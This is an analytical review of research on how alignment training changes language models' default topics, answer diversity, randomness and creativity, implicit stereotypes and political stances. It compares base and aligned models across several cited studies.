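The last column of the table comes from a separate exercise, in which Claude 4.5 Opus rated the difficulty of 31,732 texts on mathematics and programming. GPT-OSS tended to write about algorithm design and number theory. Llama and Qwen mostly wrote about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran. In mathematics these three families favoured algebra, often just arithmetic or simple polynomials. The rating instructions classed every competition or interview problem as expert-level, which raises the score of any model that often writes such problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts, those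 from GPT-OSS still tended to be placed at the upper levels of difficulty, but the gaps between families were smaller.

The labeller was also one of the models being tested, which might have distorted the topic counts too. As a check, Claude and Gemini relabelled 32,768 of the texts. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72 to 75 per cent of them, and all three agreed on 63 per cent. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology. All three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in programming and mathematics, so at least that result doesn't depend on which model did the labelling.

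### Families share their defaults

Models from the same family mostly wrote about the same things. Kwon and Zou measured the similarity of two models' topics as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions with nothing in common score 0. The two GPT-OSS models, one six times the size of the other, scored 0.94. The instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93. Only the two DeepSeek models were noticeably different from each other.

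They also split the seeds into random halves and compared the topics that the two halves drew from the same model family, which gives a baseline for these scores. The divergence averaged 0.064, or a similarity of about 0.94. The topics therefore differed about as little between the two GPT-OSS models as between two random halves of the seeds.

A simple classifier produced similar results. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and identified the right model family for 80.4 per cent of texts but the right model for only 49.6 per cent.

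How often a model writes about a subject unprompted is a poor guide to how well it handles that subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 per cent of its texts, the lowest rate of any model family, but Kwon and Zou argue that it is not necessarily worse at legal tasks. They cite a 2023 legal benchmark that predates GPT-OSS and give no scores for the model, so this is more of an argument than a finding. The argument is still reasonable, because a legal question supplies the subject, and how rarely the model writes about law unprompted then hardly matters.

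### Signs of an assistant

Some of the output reads like an assistant's, although nothing in the input suggested one. The best examples are in the repetitive loops that the researchers removed before labelling. Loops occurred in 6.8 per cent of all texts, from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. One GPT-OSS text keeps repeating the end of a helpful conversation, with offers of further assistance and wishes for a fantastic day.

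Kwon and Zou searched the loops for four polite expressions: "let me know", "feel free to", "thank" and "best regards". They found these expressions in 27.8 per cent of Qwen's repetitive texts, 26.9 per cent of GPT-OSS's, 14.6 per cent of Llama's and 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek's. The Qwen texts with these expressions make up about 3 per cent of everything it wrote.

These may not all come from alignment training, since a base model also learns from plenty of emails and forum posts in which people thank each other and sign off with "best regards". The emojis in two-thirds of Qwen's polite loops look a little more like a chatbot's style.

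Other loops seem to come from pretraining. Llama's include links to social media pages, and two links in one text led to real accounts when the researchers checked in January 2026. Text like that almost certainly comes from the web. One DeepSeek text took the form of a data file with a mathematics question from a "human" and a solution from "gpt", a format that people use to store chatbot conversations. DeepSeek may have memorised an example from its training or made one up in the same format.

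Models often ask a clarifying question when they are given a neutral seed inside the template, which is another sign of alignment training. Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training, where models learn to work out what a user wants. They are probably right, though a base model might also respond with a question if it saw the layout of a conversation. The behaviour depends on the template, so it doesn't explain the mathematics and fiction that models write without one.

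### A prior "before alignment"?

*What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a blog post from Together AI, where Kwon works, describes the output as a glimpse of a model's "learned generative prior before alignment and prompting take over". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the paper's appendix lists eleven instruct models, four reasoning models, one hybrid and no base model, and leaving out the template doesn't undo their alignment training.

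Without a base model for comparison, the mathematics GPT-OSS writes could come from pretraining, alignment training or both. The similarity between models in the same family doesn't show which, because models from one developer are likely to share data at both stages.

No published study appears to have compared the topics that a base model and its aligned version write about when given neutral seeds. Researchers have compared topics on real requests. *Narrowing the Horizon*, for example, found that post-training made renewable energy more prominent in answers about the climate crisis and nuclear energy less so. Neutral seeds would make a fair comparison easier, because a seed like "Actually," isn't a request and both models can simply continue it. Base versions of at least two of the sixteen models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are available.

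Those two are among the eight pairs of base and instruct models in the closest existing experiment, on how models refer to themselves. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, running each instruct model with and without its template and each base model without one. Ten of the prompts left the content open, such as "There is no user request. Generate." Claude Opus 4.8 scored the self-reference in each text from 0 (none) to 2 (strong). On the open prompts, the average score was 0.04 for the base models, 0.09 for the instruct models without a template and 0.63 for the instruct models with one.

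More than 90 per cent of the increase therefore depended on the template. This gives Together AI's description some support, since without the template, self-reference in the instruct models fell almost to the level of their base models. But self-reference is a trait that should fade when nothing suggests an assistant, and removing the template may affect subjects such as mathematics differently. A prompt that mentions a missing user request isn't entirely neutral either.

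An instruct model without its template can be quite unlike its base model even in how it describes itself. Maczan asked the models about themselves and counted how often they denied having feelings or abilities, and how often they claimed to feel or experience something.

| | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denials | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

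Without the template, the instruct models made denials three times as often as the base models. They also claimed experiences nearly three times as often (15 per cent against 5.5 per cent), although they almost never did so with the template. The base models' lower rate suggests that most of the instruct models' tendency to claim experiences arose after pretraining. Without the base models for comparison, a researcher might have mistaken it for a pretraining habit that the template suppresses.

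### A template with no request

A bare chat template leaves the subject as open as a neutral seed does, but it indicates who is supposed to be writing. In 2024, Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the markers that open a user's turn. They did this to obtain training data, because Meta had released the model's weights but not its alignment data. They collected 4 million requests that the model wrote in this way and had it answer them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sorted the requests from the 70-billion-parameter model and labelled more than half as requests for information. Creative writing came next, followed by advice, planning and mathematics. A safety classifier flagged less than 1 per cent of the data as potentially harmful.

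These requests show what the model predicts users will write. This differs from its default for answers, so a large share of factual questions doesn't mean that the model would favour factual topics when it writes as an assistant.

The method's success is a little puzzling, because developers often train a model only on the assistant's half of each example, which gives it no direct practice in writing requests. Xu and colleagues report good results even for models trained this way. They suggest that a model implicitly memorises the distribution of requests, but leave the question to later work.

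Barbero and colleagues studied OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They generated a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version with a bare template, then used embeddings to find the closest match to each among 939,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. One text repeated an arithmetic question from the data with little changed except the incorrect answer options. String comparisons miss many such matches because a few changed numbers lower the similarity score.

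They also tried an input with no template, only the token that marks the beginning of a text. The average similarity to the closest SFT example, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.857 with that token and 0.892 with the template, so the template brings the output modestly closer to the alignment data. The figure of 0.857 is hard to interpret by itself, because almost any text will be fairly close to at least one of 939,000 examples. A score for the base model would have shown how much of the similarity came from alignment training.

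For reinforcement learning, Barbero and colleagues did compare the trained model with its base model. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen 2.5 base model further trained on questions with known answers. Given the start of its template, the trained model wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. Many training questions were more likely under the trained model than under the base model, and the probability of some had risen from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to produce questions. Barbero and colleagues don't know the mechanism.

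GPT-OSS, a pair of reasoning models, may write mathematics and code so often partly because training on mathematics answers also makes mathematics questions more likely. The Qwen models give some reason to doubt this guess. The instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B wrote about nearly the same subjects, which would be odd if reasoning training were the main cause, but the instruct version may also have been trained on plenty of mathematics.

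### How the template narrows an answer

Yun and colleagues found that models also give less varied answers to ordinary requests when the instruction is in a chat template than when it is given bare. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which reflects how uncertain the model is and is zero when only one token is possible. The narrowing begins early, with consistently lower entropy under the template over the first 50 tokens of answers to 128 instructions.

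This sensitivity to format seems to come largely from post-training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B the same texts to read, placed in an assistant's turn, in a user's turn or outside any template. The instruct version was most certain about the next token when the text was in an assistant's turn, while format had only a modest effect on the base version. Using identical input avoids the usual difficulty of finding a fair prompt for both versions, but the experiment measures certainty while reading and gives little evidence of which subjects a model would choose.

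Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. After SFT, the model was more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, but only when the text was in an assistant's turn. After DPO, the same difference also appeared in a user's turn and with no template. The effect therefore spread beyond the template during training, at least in this model, which is another reason not to treat output without a template as evidence of what the model was like before alignment.

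Raising the temperature only partly counteracts the template. Yun and colleagues found that variety increased with temperature in both formats, but much less with the template. Asking the model to be creative had mixed results. In a small Llama model with the template, the request raised the entropy of news topics, their measure of variety, from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 of the bare instruction. For book recommendations, it lowered entropy from 2.15 to 0.95, while the bare instruction gave 3.23. Many of the reported entropies exceed the maximum of 1 that the paper's formula allows, so they are useful only for comparing formats within a task.

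To test whether training with the chat template matters, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same examples with and without chat formatting, then used each model in the format it had learned. The model trained without a template gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks. The gain was substantial for news and factual questions but very small for two tasks that asked for the end of a short story, and book recommendations became less varied. Since the examples were the same, the format itself must have caused some of the narrowing. Adding plain, pretraining-style text, up to a third of the training data, made little difference while the chat format stayed in use.

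Removing the template from a model trained with it also makes its answers worse. The model trained with the template solved 39 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24 per cent with the bare instruction. A reward model also rated its answers to general questions higher when it had the template. Some of the extra variety without a template may therefore consist of worse answers. The model trained on plain instructions solved 44 per cent of the mathematics problems and also did better than the templated model on the general questions. The loss of quality therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and use rather than from the lack of a template.

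## How much variety do aligned models lose when a request leaves the answer open?

Researchers can measure how much variety alignment training removes by sampling many answers to the same request from a base model and from its aligned version, then comparing how much the answers vary within each set. This requires a rule for deciding how different two answers are, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result.

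### Different words, same meaning

The simplest way to compare two sentences is by the pairs of neighbouring characters they contain, counting spaces and ignoring capitals. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either one. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share 9 of 19 pairs, a similarity of 0.47. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow past us like water" share only 3 of 38, or 0.08. A program that groups answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 would put the river and thief metaphors together and treat the two water metaphors as different answers.

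Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. For a set of answers to one prompt,

semantic variety = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, it takes the K × K table of cosine similarities, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the result. These add up to one, so they act like the shares of different meanings in the set. The score is

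Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score equals 1 if all K answers mean the same thing and K if all are unrelated. If three of four answers have identical embeddings and the fourth is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.75. The semantic variety is 0.5, because three of the six pairs are unrelated.

Both measures depend on the embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Embeddings capture a metaphor's topic as well as its image, so two metaphors about time will look fairly similar even if one uses a river and the other a thief.

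A third approach uses a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, a score of 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 means they tend to contradict each other. The classifier compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. Stories will usually score close to 1 even if they share a plot, so this measure is of little use for creative writing.

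### What happened to Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three successive stages of the Think line, three of the Instruct line, and six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and questions about contested values, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and the researchers removed any visible reasoning before comparing the answers.

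Average semantic variety fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, out of a possible 16. The base model scored slightly higher, 0.37, at its recommended settings, so the low temperature does not explain the drop.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic variety, with separate figures for the four tasks that most resemble open-ended requests. PRISM contains questions on contested topics, Alpaca contains general instructions, and WildBench contains difficult requests from real users.

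| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Kept | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| Alpaca | −56 | −7 | +9 | 46 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35 |
| WildBench | −52 | −2 | +6 | 52 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 |

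On all four of these tasks, SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety in both the Think and Instruct lines. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise that, on average, the Think line loses most of its variety at SFT, while DPO matters much more in the Instruct line. DPO's large average effect there comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting a program's output.

Most of the loss of variety listed under Instruct's SFT had already happened during Think's SFT, because the Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint. On stories, semantic variety was 0.54 in the base model, 0.24 after Think's SFT and 0.28 after Instruct's SFT.

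The models trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average. This may not show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because the training changed some of the models' abilities very little. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50 to 61 per cent right, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

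The average also hides large losses on Alpaca's general instructions, where three of the six models lost between 44 and 51 per cent of the base model's variety. The model that lost the most had been trained with general rewards. The judge also liked its answers best, preferring them to the base model's 77 per cent of the time. So reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of open-ended answers, at least when it makes them noticeably better according to a judge.

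Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety in wording by counting distinct words and phrases, adjusted for text length. On stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The aligned model used a wider range of phrases to write stories that were more similar in meaning. Some of the rise in the wording score may reflect less repetition, since a text that keeps repeating itself has few distinct phrases.

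### Removing the visible reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer directly. They report that this recovered no variety and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. They add that variety lost in training cannot be restored when the model is used.

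Their results for 12 of the 15 tasks fit the first conclusion. On those tasks, the final Think model's average semantic variety is 0.118 both with and without reasoning. But on the three summarisation tasks it roughly doubles.

| Summarisation task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
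| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, removing the reasoning brings the variety of the model's summaries almost back to the base model's level. The summaries also got worse. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98 to 50 per cent, so some of the extra variety probably comes from bad summaries. Even so, removing the reasoning does recover some variety in summaries, though it recovers none for instructions, contested questions or, with a small exception, stories.

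### Ten answers to the same question

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, made a similar comparison between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. Each version gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 clusters per question, compared with 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the instruct model.

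That striking difference was measured with the character-pair comparison described above, at the same threshold of 0.4, which can miss answers that repeat a meaning in different words. For example, Liu describes ten answers to the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and all of them convey, in varying words, that the seeds pass through harmlessly. Across all 790 questions, the instruct model's answers formed a single cluster for 40 per cent of questions by character overlap and 79 per cent by embeddings. For 322 questions, the answers formed several clusters by character overlap but only one by embeddings.

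The 79 per cent figure also needs caution. Liu tested a second embedding model on 50 questions answered by a different chatbot. The two embedding models found a single cluster for 78 and 92 per cent of the questions, but their cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of just 0.03. Liu takes the similar totals as independent confirmation. The low correlation may instead mean that at least one embedding model is fairly unreliable about which questions have varied answers, although the counts have little variation to correlate because so many questions have exactly one cluster. Liu's comparisons between models all use character overlap, so there is no base-model figure to compare with the 79 per cent.

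The measured loss of variety also depends on answer length. Liu's main experiments capped answers at 40 tokens. When the instruct model could write up to 200 tokens, its average on a subset of 50 questions rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. By this measure, most of the gap between base and instruct models disappears once the answers are a paragraph long. The share of questions where all the instruct model's answers fell into a single cluster dropped from 32 to 8 per cent. Liu puts that share at about zero for the base model at every length.

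Other models narrowed far less than Qwen3-14B. Liu followed two sequences of checkpoints from base model to final version:

| Average clusters out of 10 | Base | After SFT | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr (SFT, then DPO) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu 3 (SFT, DPO, then RL) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO, mainly because the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster rose from 1.5 to 4 per cent during the DPO stage of the Zephyr sequence. But SFT removed about as many clusters as DPO did in that sequence. In the Tulu 3 sequence, the final model was not significantly less varied than its base model. The amount of narrowing evidently depends on the training recipe, so a figure for one aligned model is not a reliable guide to another.

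### Was the lost variety worth having?

Base models make many mistakes. If a base model gives ten different answers to a question with one right answer, at least nine are wrong, and training that removes them is working as intended. In open-ended writing, a base model's off-topic or rambling answers can also be mistaken for variety.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate variety lost because models make fewer errors from real narrowing, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured semantic variety among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones. On the school mathematics problems, variety among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the total drop therefore remains when only correct answers are counted.

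The paper gives its own estimates of this share, and they differ somewhat from what its published averages imply:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers, as stated | As implied by the averages for the final Instruct model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 83% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
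| Harder Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% | 10% |

The largest disagreement is for the short programs. 38 and 62 add up to 100, so the text may have swapped the share that remains with the share that disappears.

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety seems to have been errors. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax of correct programs, using a score that is higher when programs differ more. For HumanEval solutions, the score fell only slightly, from 0.59 in the base model to 0.53 in Think, which supports this. On the short programs it fell from 0.93 to 0.59, so Think's correct solutions were more alike there.

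A weakness of the method is that it counts a prompt only if the model produced at least two correct answers to it. The base model solves fewer problems, probably the easier ones, so the two models' correct answers are partly answers to different problems.

IFEval is the closest of the six to an open-ended request. Its prompts ask for writing that meets checkable conditions, such as a minimum length or a required format, and largely leave the content open. Between 83 and 91 per cent of the loss of variety remains after removing responses that fail the conditions. But dull or irrelevant writing can meet them too, so this filter is much weaker than an answer key in mathematics. Some of the remaining loss may therefore be a loss of bad writing.

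### Several views in one answer

Alignment can also shift variety from between answers to within each answer. Suppose a base model answers a question about nuclear power ten times, and each answer makes one point, about cost, safety or climate change. An aligned model might cover all three points in every answer. Its ten answers would be nearly identical, so every measure described above would show a large loss of variety, but a reader would learn more from any one of them than from one of the base model's answers.

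Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent narrowing occurs because aligned models drop poor answers and present the range of reasonable views in a single response, which is called "Overton pluralism". They found that aligned models wrote longer answers containing information that was spread over several of the base model's answers, and they found little evidence that useful information had disappeared.

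This argument works well for questions where a long answer can include everything. It works less well for stories or metaphors, because an answer normally contains only one. If someone asks for a metaphor about time and the model writes about a river, the answer leaves out the thief and the shadow. The argument also doesn't settle the matter for contested questions. On PRISM, both final Olmo 3 models kept just 22 per cent of the base model's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues say that their measures cannot show which perspectives are missing.

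According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can be true even if overall variety falls a lot. If only two of a base model's ten stories are any good, an aligned model that writes ten decent stories on four themes gives the reader more usable variety, even though its stories are more alike. Counting only good answers is probably the right way to measure what alignment training does to a user's choices. But the shift in priors remains, because the aligned model still returns to the same few themes when nothing in the request favours them.

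### When every answer is valid

Asking for a random number avoids the problem of errors, because no single number is a mistake. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, and four aligned versions of each, to generate an integer between 0 and 10, with every number equally likely. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model and threw out the small fraction in the wrong format.

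Every model favoured 7, but the base models did so only mildly, while the version that Meta aligned chose it most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the aligned models were roughly ten or more times as far off as their base models. The version trained with SFT alone was the least distorted of the aligned models. Adjusting the temperature didn't remove the difference.

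Removing errors can't explain why aligned models choose 7 so often, since 7 is no more correct than 4. Alignment seems instead to have exaggerated a preference that the base model already had. This is a slightly odd example of an alignment-induced prior, because the prompt does say how the answers should be distributed. A model that keeps choosing 7 isn't following that instruction, although you can't tell from any single reply.

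West and Potts also asked for sequences of ten numbers. Here the aligned models spread their choices more evenly and, at 70 billion parameters, three of the four came closer to uniform than the base model. They did so by avoiding repeats, and their sequences most often contained none. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average and have no repeats only about once in 650 tries. The base models came much closer to the pattern of repeats expected by chance. An aligned model can therefore produce a balanced list of different answers when its earlier answers are in its context, but still repeat itself heavily across separate conversations.

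Predictability is a disadvantage in competitive games. The models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew their move probabilities and countered the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, while the gap for Meta's aligned version was 50 points. Again, the SFT-only model was closest to the base model.

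### Originality and pleasantness in poems

The poetry experiment is closer to an ordinary open-ended request. West and Potts collected five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models, on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. In separate tasks, people compared random pairs of poems and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred.

| Contests won, out of 4 | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
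| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine, synapses and neurotransmitters, while the examples from the two aligned models both feature an aroma and the morning. The aligned models appear to have lost the less obvious answers without becoming less correct.

Half the base model's poems ranked below tenth or eleventh out of 15 for preference. Across the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the people who rate answers for alignment training have similar tastes, they will reward pleasant poems, and originality will decline even if none of them dislikes it. The study is small, with four topics and 720 comparisons, and the contests reward the single best poem rather than typical quality. Still, it suggests that filtering by preference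 removes some originality along with the noise.

The removal of errors explains part of the lost variety, but probably not most of it in open-ended writing. On stories, the final Olmo 3 models lost 63 per cent of the base model's semantic variety. If 60 to 90 per cent of that loss would remain after removing bad stories, as the results for mathematics and IFEval might suggest, then errors don't account for a loss of about 38 to 57 per cent of the base model's variety. This is a rough guess because stories have no answer key. The share that would remain could well be lower, since the judge preferred the aligned models' stories at least 97 per cent of the time and many of the stories that disappeared may have been poor.

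### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within a model from similarity between models. They report both, and call the combination the "Artificial Hivemind". The distinction matters because a user could still get variety by switching models if, for example, one always wrote about rivers and another always wrote about thieves.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges their evidence that answers to the request for a metaphor about time fall into two clusters, the river and the weaver. The team plotted the answers, ran clustering and spectral analyses, and had language models label what each answer compared time to. None of these supported the two-cluster description. The river still seems to be a common answer, since it and the weaver also dominated the templated answers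 that Kwon and Zou collected. But the answers seem to have more structure than two clusters would capture.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a description of an iPhone case, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that much of the reported homogeneity comes from answering the same prompt. They still find a residual effect, and they leave open whether the Hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity, which contradicts the view that only changes to training can help.

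The baseline problem is less serious when a study compares a base model with its aligned version. Both models answer the same prompts, so any similarity caused by the topic alone would appear in both sets of answers.

Similarity between aligned models does not by itself show that alignment training caused it, because models from different companies learn from overlapping web text and may also be trained on answers from the same teacher models. To test the effect of alignment training, researchers would have to measure how similar several base models' answers are to one another, then do the same for their aligned versions on the same prompts. Greater similarity among the aligned versions would point to alignment training.

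That test and the comparisons with Olmo, Llama, Mistral and Qwen all need base models. No base version of a current closed model appears to be publicly available, so outside researchers can't make such comparisons for those models. Liu's experiments cover only open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B narrowed the most, but it has no public checkpoint from after SFT that would show when its variety disappeared.

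## Do the priors also affect opinions, stereotypes and the content of stories?

For each of stereotypes, political opinions and fiction, at least one study that included a base model found that the model favoured different answers after alignment training, or favoured the same ones more or less strongly. A model's answers can also become more alike without a change in which answer it favours.

### Word associations about race

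Psychologists study implicit stereotypes by testing how readily people link one word with another. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Aligned but Blind*. They gave 9,232 prompts about negative traits, guilt and weapons to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. In the implicit prompts, they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with other words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", without indicating which belongs with which. In the explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet.

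| Answers that link "black" with the negative words | Base | Aligned | Unbiased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

After alignment training, the model rejected most of the stereotypes when asked about them directly, but it reproduced them more often when asked only to pair words.

The size of the shift is uncertain. Both of the base model's scores are fairly close to chance, which is also how a model would score if it couldn't follow the task. The researchers also took the most likely answer every time, so a slight but consistent lean towards one pairing would look like near-total bias.

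Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model treats the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes doesn't take effect. When the prompts stated that the words were colours, the model made the biased pairing 93.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompts used names associated with race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5 per cent.

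They looked for evidence inside the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for "black" and "white" from a pairing prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change for "race". The aligned model scored 0.188, nearly the same as when the first prompt was plainly about colours (0.189), while the base model scored −0.022. With race-associated names, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it can represent race when the context is clear.

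They then replaced the aligned 8B model's activations for the two words with activations recorded from a phrase about race, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced biased pairings to 42.4 per cent. Replacing the activations is the cleaner test, because the fine-tuning examples also contain statements about discrimination, so the model learns more from them than the meaning of two words. Since most pairings were still biased after that test, the confusion with colours probably explains only part of the effect.

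The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1 per cent for the 70B model. The proposed mechanism depends on safety training that takes effect once the model recognises race, but that training seems to have been much weaker in the 8B model, which the researchers examined most closely.

The aligned model makes these colour pairings more often than the base model does, and no prompt asks for them. That makes them a good candidate for an alignment-induced prior, probably an unintended one, whether or not they express a racial stereotype. They might not, since English has long used black for bad things and white for innocent ones. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if it can plausibly be read as racial, whatever its cause.

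Visible reasoning may weaken such associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a similar test of fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and reports that reasoning weakened the associations in some cases.

### When a model's stances settle

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models and tracked the opinions they expressed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Two of the models were from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", and collected five free-text answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

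SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points. The change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks and answers, raised the average probability of a neutral stance by 1 point and that of a supportive stance by 15.

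These shifts match the datasets. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the model in those conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, models trained on WildChat learned this tendency from GPT-3.5's answers.

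They conclude that preference optimisation usually does little to change the stances set by SFT. In the two popular datasets they used, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style. But their figures for one of the datasets show some sizeable changes. Support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, both more than the 15-point rise from SFT on Alpaca, which they treat as a real effect. Neutrality fell on all three topics they report under all three algorithms.

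To test a stronger signal, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they reversed the labels. The effect of a preference dataset on opinions therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and the model's existing stance.

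Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β kept their DPO models closer to the starting model. This conflicts with the theory of reward training, in which a smaller β lets the optimal model move further away. Their training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the paper may have the direction wrong.

That study does not address what pretraining contributes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the training data for three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data for OLMo 3, by 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data and by 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data. However, less than 3 per cent of the documents in either the SFT or the DPO data leaned left or right.

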